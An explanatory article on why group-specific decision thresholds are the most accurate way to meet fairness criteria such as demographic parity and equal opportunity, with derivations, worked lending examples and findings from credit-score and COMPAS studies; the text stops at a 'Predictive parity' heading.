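# Group-specific decision thresholds: why they are optimal for fair classification when the data distribution is known, and why they are hard to estimate from imbalanced data

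## What are decision thresholds, and what would make them fair to groups?

A decision threshold is the value that a person's score must exceed for a decision to be positive. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use statistical models to produce these scores. Group-specific thresholds depend on the person's group, such as sex, race or age band. They are usually the most accurate way to meet the common statistical definitions of group fairness if the decision maker knows the distribution of features and outcomes in the population. In practice, decision makers have only a sample of past records, often with few from the smaller group.

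### From a probability to a yes or no

A lender, for example, must accept or reject each loan applicant. It knows the applicant's features x, such as income and past debts, and perhaps the applicant's group a. It does not know the outcome Y, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Repayment is the "positive" outcome here only in the sense that it is the event the model predicts. In work on criminal courts, the positive outcome is usually a new offence, and a positive decision can mean detention.

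Among all people with features x and group a, some share would repay. That share is the true probability:

η(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

No one observes η directly, so the lender uses a score, which is a model's estimate of η for each applicant. A wrong decision based on the score is either a false positive (a loan to someone who defaults) or a false negative (a refusal to someone who would have repaid).

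Suppose for a moment that the lender did know η. If both mistakes cost the same, it should accept whenever repayment is more likely than default, which puts the threshold at 1/2. Lenders rarely face equal costs, though. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Accepting an applicant costs (1 − η) × c_FP on average, and rejecting the same applicant costs η × c_FN. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

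η > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold in a slightly more general form, in which correct decisions can also have costs. A rule that uses the threshold is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule has a lower expected cost when the distribution is known. When the costs are equal, the threshold is again 1/2, and the Bayes-optimal rule makes the fewest errors.

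The German credit data, a set of bank records that researchers often use to test such methods, come with a cost of 5 for lending to a bad customer and 1 for turning away a good one. The formula puts the threshold at 5/6, or about 0.83. An applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.80 costs the bank 0.20 × 5 = 1.00 on average if it accepts and 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 if it refuses. So the bank refuses, although four out of five such people would repay. At a probability of 0.85, accepting costs 0.75 and refusing costs 0.85, so the bank accepts.

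The formula can also be used to calculate the costs that a threshold implies. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) examined FICO scores, which are American credit scores from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates. In data from 2003, that cut-off corresponded to an 82 percent chance that a person would not default on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. If a lender breaks even at 82 percent, a false positive costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a false negative.

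### Calibration

All of this assumes that the lender can treat a score as a probability, which it can if the score is calibrated. A score is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s for all s. For example, 70 percent of applicants with a score of 0.7 should repay.

The outcome of a single loan can't show whether a predicted probability of 0.7 was right, so checking calibration takes many cases. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the check with rain forecasts from a 1920 paper. The forecast chance of rain was between 40 and 49 percent on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53 percent. These results suggest the forecasts were somewhat too low, though 15 cases are too few to be sure.

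Calibration is a weaker property than equality with η. A model that gave every applicant the same score, the overall share who repay, would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell applicants apart. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a decision maker who sees only a calibrated score should apply to it the same cost-based threshold that would be right for the true probability. If the score is not calibrated, that threshold can lead to worse decisions. For example, if only 70 percent of the applicants with a score of 0.85 repay, the bank in the German example accepts them at an average cost of 1.50 each, when refusing them would cost 0.70.

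A score can also be calibrated for the population as a whole but not within each group. Suppose that a credit score of 620 meant 82 percent repayment in one group and 76 percent in another. A lender who only wanted to maximize profit would then set a different cut-off for each group to correct for the miscalibration. Cut-offs that a fairness requirement imposes differ between groups even when the score is calibrated within each one.

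### Four criteria for fairness between groups

The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group A would repay a loan, and 32 of 100 from group B would. The lender's model gives a score of 0.8 to 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and a score of 0.2 to everyone else. The score is calibrated within each group, so 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay, as would 20% of those who score 0.2. Rejecting someone who would repay costs the lender as much as accepting someone who would default, and the lender accepts everyone who scores above 1/2.

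| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Rejected | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

Four criteria dominate the literature on group fairness, and each compares a different ratio from this table.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Acceptance rate: those accepted, out of everyone | 50% | 20% |
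| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: those accepted, out of those who would repay | 80% | 50% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate: those accepted, out of those who would default | 80% and 20% | 50% and 6% |
| Predictive parity | Those who would repay, out of those accepted | 80% | 80% |

So a calibrated score with one threshold for everyone meets predictive parity here but fails the other fairness criteria. Half of the group B applicants who would have repaid get no loan, compared with a fifth of those in group A.

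Demographic parity ignores the outcome. The demographic disparity is the gap between the two acceptance rates, here 30 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity because a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, and because it would rule out even a perfect predictor, which in this example would accept 50 people from A and 32 from B. They proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements, because a perfect predictor always meets both. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Both replacements depend heavily on the recorded outcome, so they inherit any bias in it.

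Predictive parity defines fairness from the decision maker's perspective. It requires that accepted people be equally likely to have the positive outcome in both groups. This is close to calibration but not identical. When scores take more than the two values in the example, a calibrated score can violate predictive parity, because accepted people may score just above the threshold in one group and far above it in the other.

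The best-known quarrel over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the tool met predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, went through the same data and found that both were right. The base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and she proved that, with p for the base rate and PPV for the share of positive decisions that are correct, every classifier obeys

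false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate,

so that a rule which makes any false positives cannot equalize all three of these rates between groups whose base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores: calibration within groups is compatible with equal average scores among the positives of both groups, and among the negatives of both, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

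Someone therefore has to choose a fairness criterion, and that choice determines the thresholds. Lowering one group's threshold raises its acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and any shared threshold gives the 50 percent group a higher false positive rate. Lowering the 30 percent group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent, which matches the other group's. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) showed in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that a single threshold on the true probability is best for a decision maker with no fairness requirement, and that under demographic parity or equal false positive rates the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group.

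### Where to intervene

A developer can try to make a classifier fairer at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data, for instance by reweighting records or adding synthetic ones. In-processing builds the fairness requirement into the model's training. Post-processing, which includes setting group-specific thresholds, changes the model's decisions without changing the model. Group-specific thresholds are practical because setting them requires only scores, group membership and outcomes for a set of past cases, not access to the features or the training pipeline. However, the decision maker must know each person's group when making the decision, which the law may not allow.

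### Three problems with the data

People often use "imbalance" to describe three different faults in the data from those past cases, each of which causes different problems.

Group imbalance means that one group supplies far fewer records than another. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81 percent of the records in the German credit data come from people over 25, and that the base rate of good credit is 73 percent among them and 58 percent among younger people. A sample of 1,000 people with that make-up would contain 190 younger applicants, about 110 of them good risks. If the bank holds out a fifth of the sample from training, it has about 22 young good risks to use in setting a threshold for equal opportunity. The decision on each one changes the measured true positive rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

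A shortage of records can also distort the score itself. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses a model that does not use the group and learns from both groups pooled together. As the larger group's share rises above one half, the model's boundary between yes and no shifts to fit that group. The gap in true positive rates between the groups grows at least in proportion to the amount by which the share exceeds one half, even with unlimited data. The result assumes that, just below the boundary, members of the smaller group are more likely to be positive than members of the larger group with the same features.

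How much this matters in practice is debatable. Ceccon and colleagues removed increasing fractions of the disadvantaged group from the training data, sometimes all of it, and tested the models on unaltered data. Fairness suffered less than they expected from earlier work, and wrong labels did more harm than leaving people out. But they trained their models only for accuracy and set no group-specific thresholds. Their finding is therefore about how group imbalance affects a model's scores, and doesn't tell us how well a lender could set a threshold for young customers using data on only 22 good ones.

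Class imbalance means that one outcome is far rarer than the other, as with fraud. A model that never predicts fraud is then right nearly all the time, so accuracy is a poor guide. Some learning methods produce such a model. Elkan notes that C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, often cuts the tree back to a single node when one class is rare. Everyone then gets the same score, and no threshold can separate them. If one group is also small, its cases of the rare outcome are even scarcer. In the fraud data that *Fair for a few* (2025) examines, the rarest of the four combinations of age group and outcome is fraud among older people. The number of such cases limits the size of any sample that represents all four combinations equally without duplicating records.

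Developers often respond by training on equal numbers of both classes. This changes the threshold they need, because the scores then fit a balanced population instead of the real one. If a model learned from balanced classes and the real population has four positives for every negative, the true odds are four times the odds implied by the score, so a threshold of 1/2 on the true probability becomes 0.2 on the score, as Silva Filho and colleagues work out. Elkan advised training on the data as they come and setting the threshold according to the misclassification costs.

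A sample is unrepresentative if it differs from the population in which the thresholds will apply, whatever its size. A group that makes up 5 percent of both the population and the records is small but fairly represented, while a sample with equal numbers from each group may be badly skewed. A lender's own records are unrepresentative because they show who repays only among the people it accepted. If the sample and the population differ only in base rate, the odds correction above repairs the scores, provided that the lender knows each group's true base rate. The correction assumes that people who repay in the sample resemble those who repay in the population, and likewise for people who default. That assumption fails if past loan officers accepted only the safest-looking members of group B, and collecting more records in the same way then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

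## Why is the most accurate fair rule a separate threshold for each group?

Under demographic parity, a lender must accept the same share of every group. Suppose it accepts 40 percent of each. Within one group, it makes the fewest errors by accepting the 40 percent of people with the highest true probability of repaying. If it refused someone with a 0.7 probability and accepted someone from the same group with a 0.5 probability, swapping the two decisions would keep the group's acceptance rate the same and reduce the expected number of errors by 0.4.

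Accepting the top 40 percent of a group means setting a threshold for that group. If one group's members mostly have higher probabilities than the other's, its threshold must be higher to accept 40 percent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use this argument in their proof for demographic parity. The argument doesn't determine which common acceptance rate is best, but a short calculation does, and it also gives a formula for both thresholds.

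### The derivation

Call the groups 1 and 0, and let p₁ and p₀ be their shares of the population. Let f(x, a) equal 1 if the rule accepts a person with features x from group a, and 0 if it refuses. Accepting the person is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing is a mistake with probability η. If E stands for the average over the population, the error rate is

error = E[f(1 − η) + (1 − f)η] = E[η] − E[f(2η − 1)].

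No decision rule can change E[η], the overall base rate, so the most accurate rule maximizes E[f(2η − 1)]. The term 2η − 1 is the expected reduction in errors from accepting a person instead of refusing. Accepting a person reduces expected errors by 0.8 at η = 0.9 and increases them by 0.4 at η = 0.3. Without a fairness requirement, the lender accepts everyone for whom 2η − 1 is positive, so the threshold on η is 1/2.

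The demographic disparity is also an average over the population:

disparity = E[f × w], where w = 1/p₁ for members of group 1 and w = −1/p₀ for members of group 0.

Each acceptance therefore raises or lowers the disparity by an amount that depends only on the person's group. If group 0 makes up a fifth of the population, accepting one of its members changes the disparity four times as much as accepting a member of group 1, because one person is a larger share of a smaller group.

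To hold the disparity at zero while maximizing the gain, attach a price t to it, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. The lender now maximizes

E[f(2η − 1)] − t × E[f × w] = E[f × (2η − 1 − t × w)].

Every person contributes one term to this average, and the term depends on nothing about the person except η and the group. The lender can decide each case separately. It should accept exactly the people whose term is positive, which means

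- in group 1, everyone with η > 1/2 + t/(2p₁);
- in group 0, everyone with η > 1/2 − t/(2p₀).

It remains to choose t so that the two groups have equal acceptance rates. As t rises, group 1's threshold goes up and group 0's goes down, so the disparity can only shrink. If the probabilities are spread smoothly, it passes through zero at some value of t, and the lender can find that value by trying one number after another. (If many people share exactly the same probability, the rule may need a coin toss for those at the threshold, as Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, proves.)

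The resulting pair of thresholds is the fair Bayes-optimal rule. It satisfies parity, and no rule scores higher on the penalized objective. Any rule that satisfies parity has zero disparity, so its penalty is zero and its penalized objective equals its gain in accuracy. Therefore, no other rule that satisfies parity is more accurate.

*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives the thresholds in this form. It also covers a lender who tolerates some disparity, say five percentage points. The formula is the same, but the lender stops raising t once the gap shrinks to five points. If a single threshold already keeps the gap within five points, t is zero and the thresholds stay equal. When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, Elkan's cost-based threshold replaces 1/2, and the shifts keep the same proportions.

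### A worked example

Suppose the majority is 80 percent of the population, with η uniform between 0 and 1, and the minority is the other 20 percent, with η uniform between 0 and 0.8. The base rates are then 50 and 40 percent. A single threshold of 1/2 accepts half of the majority but only 37.5 percent of the minority, because 0.3 of the minority's 0.8-wide range lies above 1/2.

A majority threshold of s₁ accepts a share 1 − s₁, and a minority threshold of s₀ accepts a share 1 − s₀/0.8. These shares are equal when s₁ = 1.25 × s₀. Putting in the formulas, with p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2, gives

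0.5 + 0.625t = 1.25 × (0.5 − 2.5t),

and so t = 1/30.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Accepted with one threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% |
| Threshold under parity | 0.521 | 0.417 |
| Accepted under parity | 47.9% | 47.9% |

In a population of 1,000, the fair rule rejects about 17 majority members whom the single threshold would accept, and accepts about 21 minority members whom the single threshold would reject. The error rate rises from 25.75 to 25.96 percent, or about two extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions.

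Other pairs of thresholds also satisfy parity but produce more error. If the lender left the minority's threshold at 0.5, it would have to raise the majority's to 0.625, which would add 1.25 points of error. If it lowered only the minority's threshold, to 0.4, it would add 0.25 points. The optimal pair moves both thresholds, but mostly the minority's.

The minority's threshold moves down by 0.083 and the majority's up by 0.021, a ratio of four to one. Under the formula, this ratio always equals p₁/p₀, whatever the shape of the distributions. In a population of 1,000, a lender can close the gap by one percentage point by refusing 8 more people from the majority or accepting 2 more from the minority. The fair rule is most accurate when both options add the same number of expected errors, so each of the 2 acceptances must add four times as many as each of the 8 refusals. At the optimum, refusing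 a majority member at 0.521 adds 0.042 expected errors and accepting a minority member at 0.417 adds 0.167, so either option adds a third of an error in total.

So the group with the fewest records has the threshold that moves furthest. With a sample of 1,000 people, a lender would have 800 for estimating the threshold that barely moves and 200 for estimating the other. In the German credit data, where 81 percent of people are over 25, the younger group's threshold would move 4.3 times as far as the older group's. With more than two groups, the population-weighted average of the thresholds is still 1/2, as in the example, where 0.8 × 0.521 + 0.2 × 0.417 = 0.5. A very small group can therefore have a threshold far from 1/2 while the other groups' thresholds hardly change.

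### What each further step toward parity costs

The value t is the rate at which error rises as the lender removes the last of the disparity. At t = 1/30, removing one more percentage point of disparity raises error by about 0.03 points. The rate is lower when the lender tolerates a larger disparity.

| Disparity allowed (points) | Majority threshold | Minority threshold | Added error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
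| 12.5 (no requirement) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.504 | 0.483 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.513 | 0.450 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.521 | 0.417 | 0.21 |

In this example the added error grows with the square of the reduction in disparity, so halving the gap adds only a quarter as much error as closing it. This is because the first decisions to change are for people near 1/2, and accepting or refusing them hardly affects accuracy. Later changes involve people further from 1/2 and affect accuracy more.

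The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of best available combinations of error and disparity. Menon and Williamson (2017) prove in *The cost of fairness in classification* that this frontier is a convex curve, so each equal cut in disparity raises error by at least as much as the one before. They also show that reversing a decision to meet the fairness requirement raises expected error in proportion to the distance between the person's true probability and the ordinary threshold. Parity therefore adds little error when many people in both groups have probabilities near that threshold, and much more when the lender has to reverse decisions about people far from it. If the lender's unconstrained rule already meets the fairness requirement, the requirement adds no error.

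The curve shows what a lender who knows η exactly can achieve. No method using the same features can do better, and one that works from a sample can fall short of the curve in accuracy, fairness or both.

### The link to the Neyman-Pearson lemma

This kind of reasoning is older than work on fairness. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson studied how a hypothesis test can detect a real effect as often as possible while raising false alarms in at most, say, 5 percent of cases where there is no effect. Their lemma shows that the best test ranks observations by their probability under a real effect divided by their probability under no effect, then raises the alarm for observations from the top of the ranking down until the false alarms reach 5 percent.

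In its general form, the lemma covers maximizing an average E[f × φ₀] while holding another average, E[f × φ₁], fixed. The solution sets f to 1 wherever φ₀ exceeds some constant times φ₁. In a hypothesis test, φ₀ and φ₁ are the probabilities of the observation with and without the effect. In fair classification, φ₀ is the gain 2η − 1, φ₁ is the weight w, and the constant is t.

Accepting someone from the group with the lower acceptance rate reduces the disparity and so allows more acceptances in the other group, whereas an alarm in a hypothesis test always uses up some of the allowance for false alarms. This is why the lemma leads to a threshold below 1/2 for the first group and above 1/2 for the other.

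Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, use the lemma to treat several fairness criteria at once. It applies whenever the disparity is an average of f times some weight w, and the best rule then accepts people with η > 1/2 + (t/2) × w. This becomes one threshold per group if, within each group, w is either constant or a linear function of η. (The paper's summary of its formulas prints the parity shift as t/p, without the 2 in the denominator. The general formula in the same paper gives t/(2p).)

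### Equal opportunity and equal false positive rates

Equal opportunity compares true positive rates, so only people who would repay count. A person with probability η counts as η of a repayer. Let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of the whole population who belong to group 1 or group 0 and would repay. The weight for group 1 is now η/q₁ and for group 0 it is −η/q₀. The lender accepts a member of group 1 if 2η − 1 > t × η/q₁, and a little algebra gives the thresholds

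- q₁/(2q₁ − t) for group 1;
- q₀/(2q₀ + t) for group 0.

For equal opportunity, the relevant size of a group is its number of repayers. In the worked example, 40 percent of the population are majority members who would repay, and 8 percent are minority members who would. A single threshold of 1/2 gives a true positive rate of 75 percent for the majority and 60.9 percent for the minority. Setting t = 0.032 equalizes the rates at 72.9 percent, with thresholds of 0.521 for the majority and 0.417 for the minority.

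These thresholds are the same as for parity only because the minority's distribution in this example is a copy of the majority's, shrunk by a fifth. Thresholds that accept equal shares of the two groups therefore also accept equal shares of their repayers. If the minority's probabilities instead ran uniformly from 0.2 to 0.8, a single threshold of 1/2 would accept half of each group and satisfy parity. But it would accept 75 percent of the majority's repayers and 65 percent of the minority's, so equal opportunity would still require separate thresholds.

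Thresholds are also best for a decision maker who has to equalize false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove this for judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial, where a false positive is the detention of someone who would not have committed a violent crime. Suppose a rule detains 10 people with a 10 percent risk while releasing higher-risk people from the same group. On average, 9 of the 10 would have committed no violent crime. If the court instead detains 15 people from that group with a 40 percent risk, an average of 9 would also have committed none, so the false positive rate stays the same. But the court now detains 6 people, rather than 1, who would have committed a violent crime. The court can repeat such exchanges until nobody it detains has a lower risk than someone it releases from the same group, which makes the rule a threshold.

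Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, and one threshold per group usually cannot achieve both. The argument for group thresholds does not apply to predictive parity either, because that criterion divides by the number of people accepted, which depends on the rule.

### Other routes to the same thresholds

A developer can reach the optimal rule without setting group-specific thresholds explicitly, because each threshold implies a ratio of costs. The majority's threshold of 0.521 is right for a lender with no fairness requirement who thinks a false positive is 1.09 times as costly as a false negative. For the minority's threshold of 0.417, the ratio is 0.71. A developer could train a model with each group's costs and apply the ordinary threshold of 1/2 to the result. If the model learned perfectly, the decisions would be the same.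 Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban build an in-processing method this way. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) takes the same approach where several characteristics, such as sex and race, matter at once.

Changing the training data has the same effect. *FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) randomly flips some of the recorded outcomes before training. In the worked example, its formulas relabel 4 percent of the majority's repayers as defaulters and 14.3 percent of the minority's defaulters as repayers. A majority member who repays with probability η is then recorded as a repayer with probability 0.96η, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when η exceeds 0.521. For a minority member, the probability of being recorded as a repayer is 1/7 + 6η/7, which exceeds 1/2 when η exceeds 0.417.

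The theorem applies regardless of the stage at which a method enforces fairness. A pre-processing or in-processing method that reaches the best possible accuracy under demographic parity must make the same decisions as the two thresholds. The three methods can still perform differently with limited data, because each estimates η and t in its own way.

### The same argument for a rare outcome

A similar result holds for class imbalance. Plain accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare, so researchers often use balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, which weights both classes equally.

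Let π be the base rate. The true positive rate is E[f × η]/π and the false positive rate is E[f × (1 − η)]/(1 − π). Balanced accuracy is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × E[f × (η/π − (1 − η)/(1 − π))].

Each person again contributes a separate term, which is positive when η/π exceeds (1 − η)/(1 − π). This simplifies to η > π, so the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy is the base rate π.

Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016), in *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, prove this and extend it to more than two classes. In their example, the common class makes up 80 percent of cases, and a model gives one case a 70 percent chance of belonging to it. An ordinary threshold of 50 percent would assign the case to the common class. The rule for balanced accuracy divides the probability of each class by that class's share of cases and picks the class with the larger result. This gives 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for the common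 class and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for the rare one, so the rule assigns the case to the rare class because the case is more likely than average to belong to it.

*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that the best decision is positive wherever the features are at least as probable among positives as among negatives. This is a likelihood-ratio test, as in Neyman and Pearson's work, with the cut-off at 1.

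Maximizing balanced accuracy assumes a particular ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error. If 2 percent of transactions are fraudulent, the rule flags every transaction with more than a 2 percent chance of fraud. By the cost formula, that threshold is optimal for a bank that loses 49 times as much from a missed fraud as from a false alarm. A bank that knows its own costs should use them to set the threshold instead.

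McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, tested the base-rate threshold on 11 data sets with TabPFN-2.5, a neural network that classifies the rows of a table after reading up to 1,000 labeled examples, without any retraining. The rare class made up between 5 and 30 percent of the examples. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to the base rate raised the mean balanced accuracy from 0.710 to 0.793, and the mean accuracy on whichever class the model classified less accurately from 0.446 to 0.729. On one data set of financial predictions, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.500 to 0.504, because the model's scores barely distinguished the classes and changing the threshold cannot add information to the scores.

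These gains did not require estimating the threshold, because the experimenters had set the base rate themselves. Group-specific thresholds are harder to estimate, because t depends on the whole distribution of η in both groups.

Correcting for class imbalance does not correct for disparity between groups. In the worked example the overall base rate is 48 percent, so a single threshold of 0.48 maximizes balanced accuracy. It accepts 52 percent of the majority and 40 percent of the minority, which narrows the gap only from 12.5 points to 12. If the lender instead maximizes balanced accuracy within each group, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.4, which happen to satisfy parity in this example. They raise the error by 0.25 points, slightly more than the optimal pair does.

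Suppose someone sees only the lender's decisions and guesses each applicant's group from them. Menon and Williamson found that the demographic disparity equals one minus twice the balanced error of those guesses, where balanced error is one minus balanced accuracy. If there is no disparity, the guesses are no better than a coin toss.

### Who proved what

Several groups of researchers worked out the result between 2016 and 2024. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the best fair rule needs only a person's true probability η and group. This holds for every fairness criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group, including the four common ones. Their proof takes any fair rule that uses the features and builds a new rule from it. For each applicant, the new rule picks at random another person with the same η and group, and makes the decision the original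 rule would make for that person. The outcome depends on the features only through η, so the new rule has the same error rate and disparity as the original but uses only η and the group. For equal opportunity, they showed that one fixed threshold per group is enough.

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal under demographic parity and under equal false positive rates, and that the optimal rule is unique if the probabilities have a smooth distribution covering the whole range from 0 to 1. They also showed that requiring parity only among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as the same number of prior convictions, leads to a threshold for each combination of group and characteristic. They did not give formulas for the thresholds.

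Menon and Williamson (preprint 2017, published 2018) used an adjustable penalty for unfairness and derived how far each size of penalty shifts the threshold. They did not show which penalty produces a chosen level of disparity, so a user had to adjust the penalty until the disparity was acceptable. Their result also covers rules that cannot use group membership, where the threshold depends on the probability that a person belongs to the group, given their features.

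Explicit thresholds for zero disparity followed in 2019 and 2021. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues gave thresholds for any permitted level of disparity with two groups, and for zero disparity with more than two. Their 2024 paper extended the result to several fairness requirements at once, such as equalized odds.

### How much accuracy fairness costs with real scores

Two studies applied the criteria to real data and estimated what would be lost by meeting each one. Hardt and colleagues used their data set of 301,536 credit scores from Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They assumed a lender that breaks even on people with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. They compared its profit under each criterion with its profit under no fairness requirement, when it would set each group's cut-off at the score where 82 percent of that group do not default.

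| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter of what demographic parity did, and its thresholds lay between the profit-maximizing ones and those for parity. Among people who would not have defaulted, Black people had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people when everyone faced the same cut-off, but an easier time under parity.

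Equalized odds was expensive for the lender because the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for the white majority. To equalize both error rates, the lender had to predict default for every group only as accurately as it could for the group with the least accurate scores. It also had to choose at random which applicants with scores between two cut-offs got loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender could still use its more accurate scores for white applicants. Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear the cost of poor prediction, because it can invest in better scores and the applicants cannot.

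These figures depend on the definition of default, which included any debt left unpaid for at least 90 days. At the 620 cut-off, 18 percent of people defaulted in this sense, but only about 2 percent defaulted on a new loan. The researchers chose the broader definition because it showed the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly. So the ranking of the criteria is more informative than the exact percentages for a lender that cares about its own loans.

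Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, the county in the COMPAS dispute. They trained their own model, without using race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and chose thresholds that would detain 30 percent of defendants under each rule they compared. A single threshold would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who were not arrested for a violent crime, the rates would be 32 and 14 percent.

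| Requirement | Detainees a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the violent crime expected under a single threshold. Because the total number of detainees is fixed, each person detained under a fairness constraint whom the single threshold would have released replaces someone with a higher predicted risk. With 30 percent of 3,377 defendants detained, demographic parity would lead to about 170 such replacements.

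The researchers averaged their estimates over 100 random splits of the data, choosing thresholds on 70 percent of the defendants and measuring results on the rest. Their figures therefore include some error from estimating the thresholds as well as the loss from the requirement itself. The researchers also counted an arrest as a crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the model's estimates of their risk are too high, and so is the study's estimate of the loss from requiring equal detention rates.

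Such losses can arise even when groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated groups that have the same average risk but different spreads. As a simpler example, suppose one group's risks are spread uniformly from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.25 to 0.75. Half of each group would reoffend, but a threshold of 0.7 detains 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Equal detention rates would again require two thresholds, so people with the same risk could face different decisions depending on their group, which is the main objection to the rule.

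## When are separate thresholds not the best rule, even with unlimited data?

The derivation of the group thresholds assumes that the disparity is an average over the population, that the lender knows each person's true probability η, and that it wants to minimize the expected cost of its mistakes. Even with unlimited records, a lender can break any of these assumptions by choosing a fairness criterion that isn't such an average, a score less accurate than η, or a different objective.

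### Equalized odds and the coin toss

A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate for every possible threshold. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups, so with two groups, separate thresholds can satisfy it only where the two curves meet.

In the worked example, where η runs uniformly from 0 to 1 in the majority and from 0 to 0.8 in the minority, they never meet:

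| True positive rate in both groups | False positive rate, majority | False positive rate, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 15% |
| 75% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 54% |

The gap closes only if the lender accepts everybody or nobody. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because each group's ROC curve reaches every true positive rate.

Hardt and colleagues solve the problem by making one group's rule worse. The lender uses two thresholds for that group, accepts everyone above the upper one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for those in between. This reaches any point on the straight line between two points of the group's curve, including points below the curve. The best rule under equalized odds then lies on whichever group's curve is lower, which in the example is always the minority's.

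The most accurate such rule sets the minority's threshold at 0.419, which gives a true positive rate of 72.5 percent and a false positive rate of 31.0 percent. To match those rates, the lender can refuse majority applicants whose chance of repaying is below 0.278, accept those above 0.687, and toss a fair coin for the 41 percent in between. A majority applicant with a 0.68 chance of repaying is then as likely to get a loan as one with a 0.28 chance. The majority's error rate rises from 25.0 to 29.2 percent and the minority's from 28.8 to 29.6 percent. Minority applicants who would repay benefit, since 72.5 percent of them get a loan, compared with 60.9 percent under a single threshold of 1/2.

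Some populations don't need randomized decisions. If repayers have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do defaulters, the groups differ only in base rate and their ROC curves coincide. One threshold per group is then enough to equalize both error rates. If the curves only cross, a pair of thresholds can equalize the error rates at the crossing point, but that point may be a poor compromise between the two kinds of error.

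The lender can also avoid flipping a coin. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) restates a 1951 theorem that, if the features vary continuously, a rule without randomness can produce any combination of error rates that a randomized rule can. For example, the lender could accept people in the middle band if their account number is even. The lender would still refuse some people who are more likely to repay than others it accepts from the same group.

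### Predictive parity

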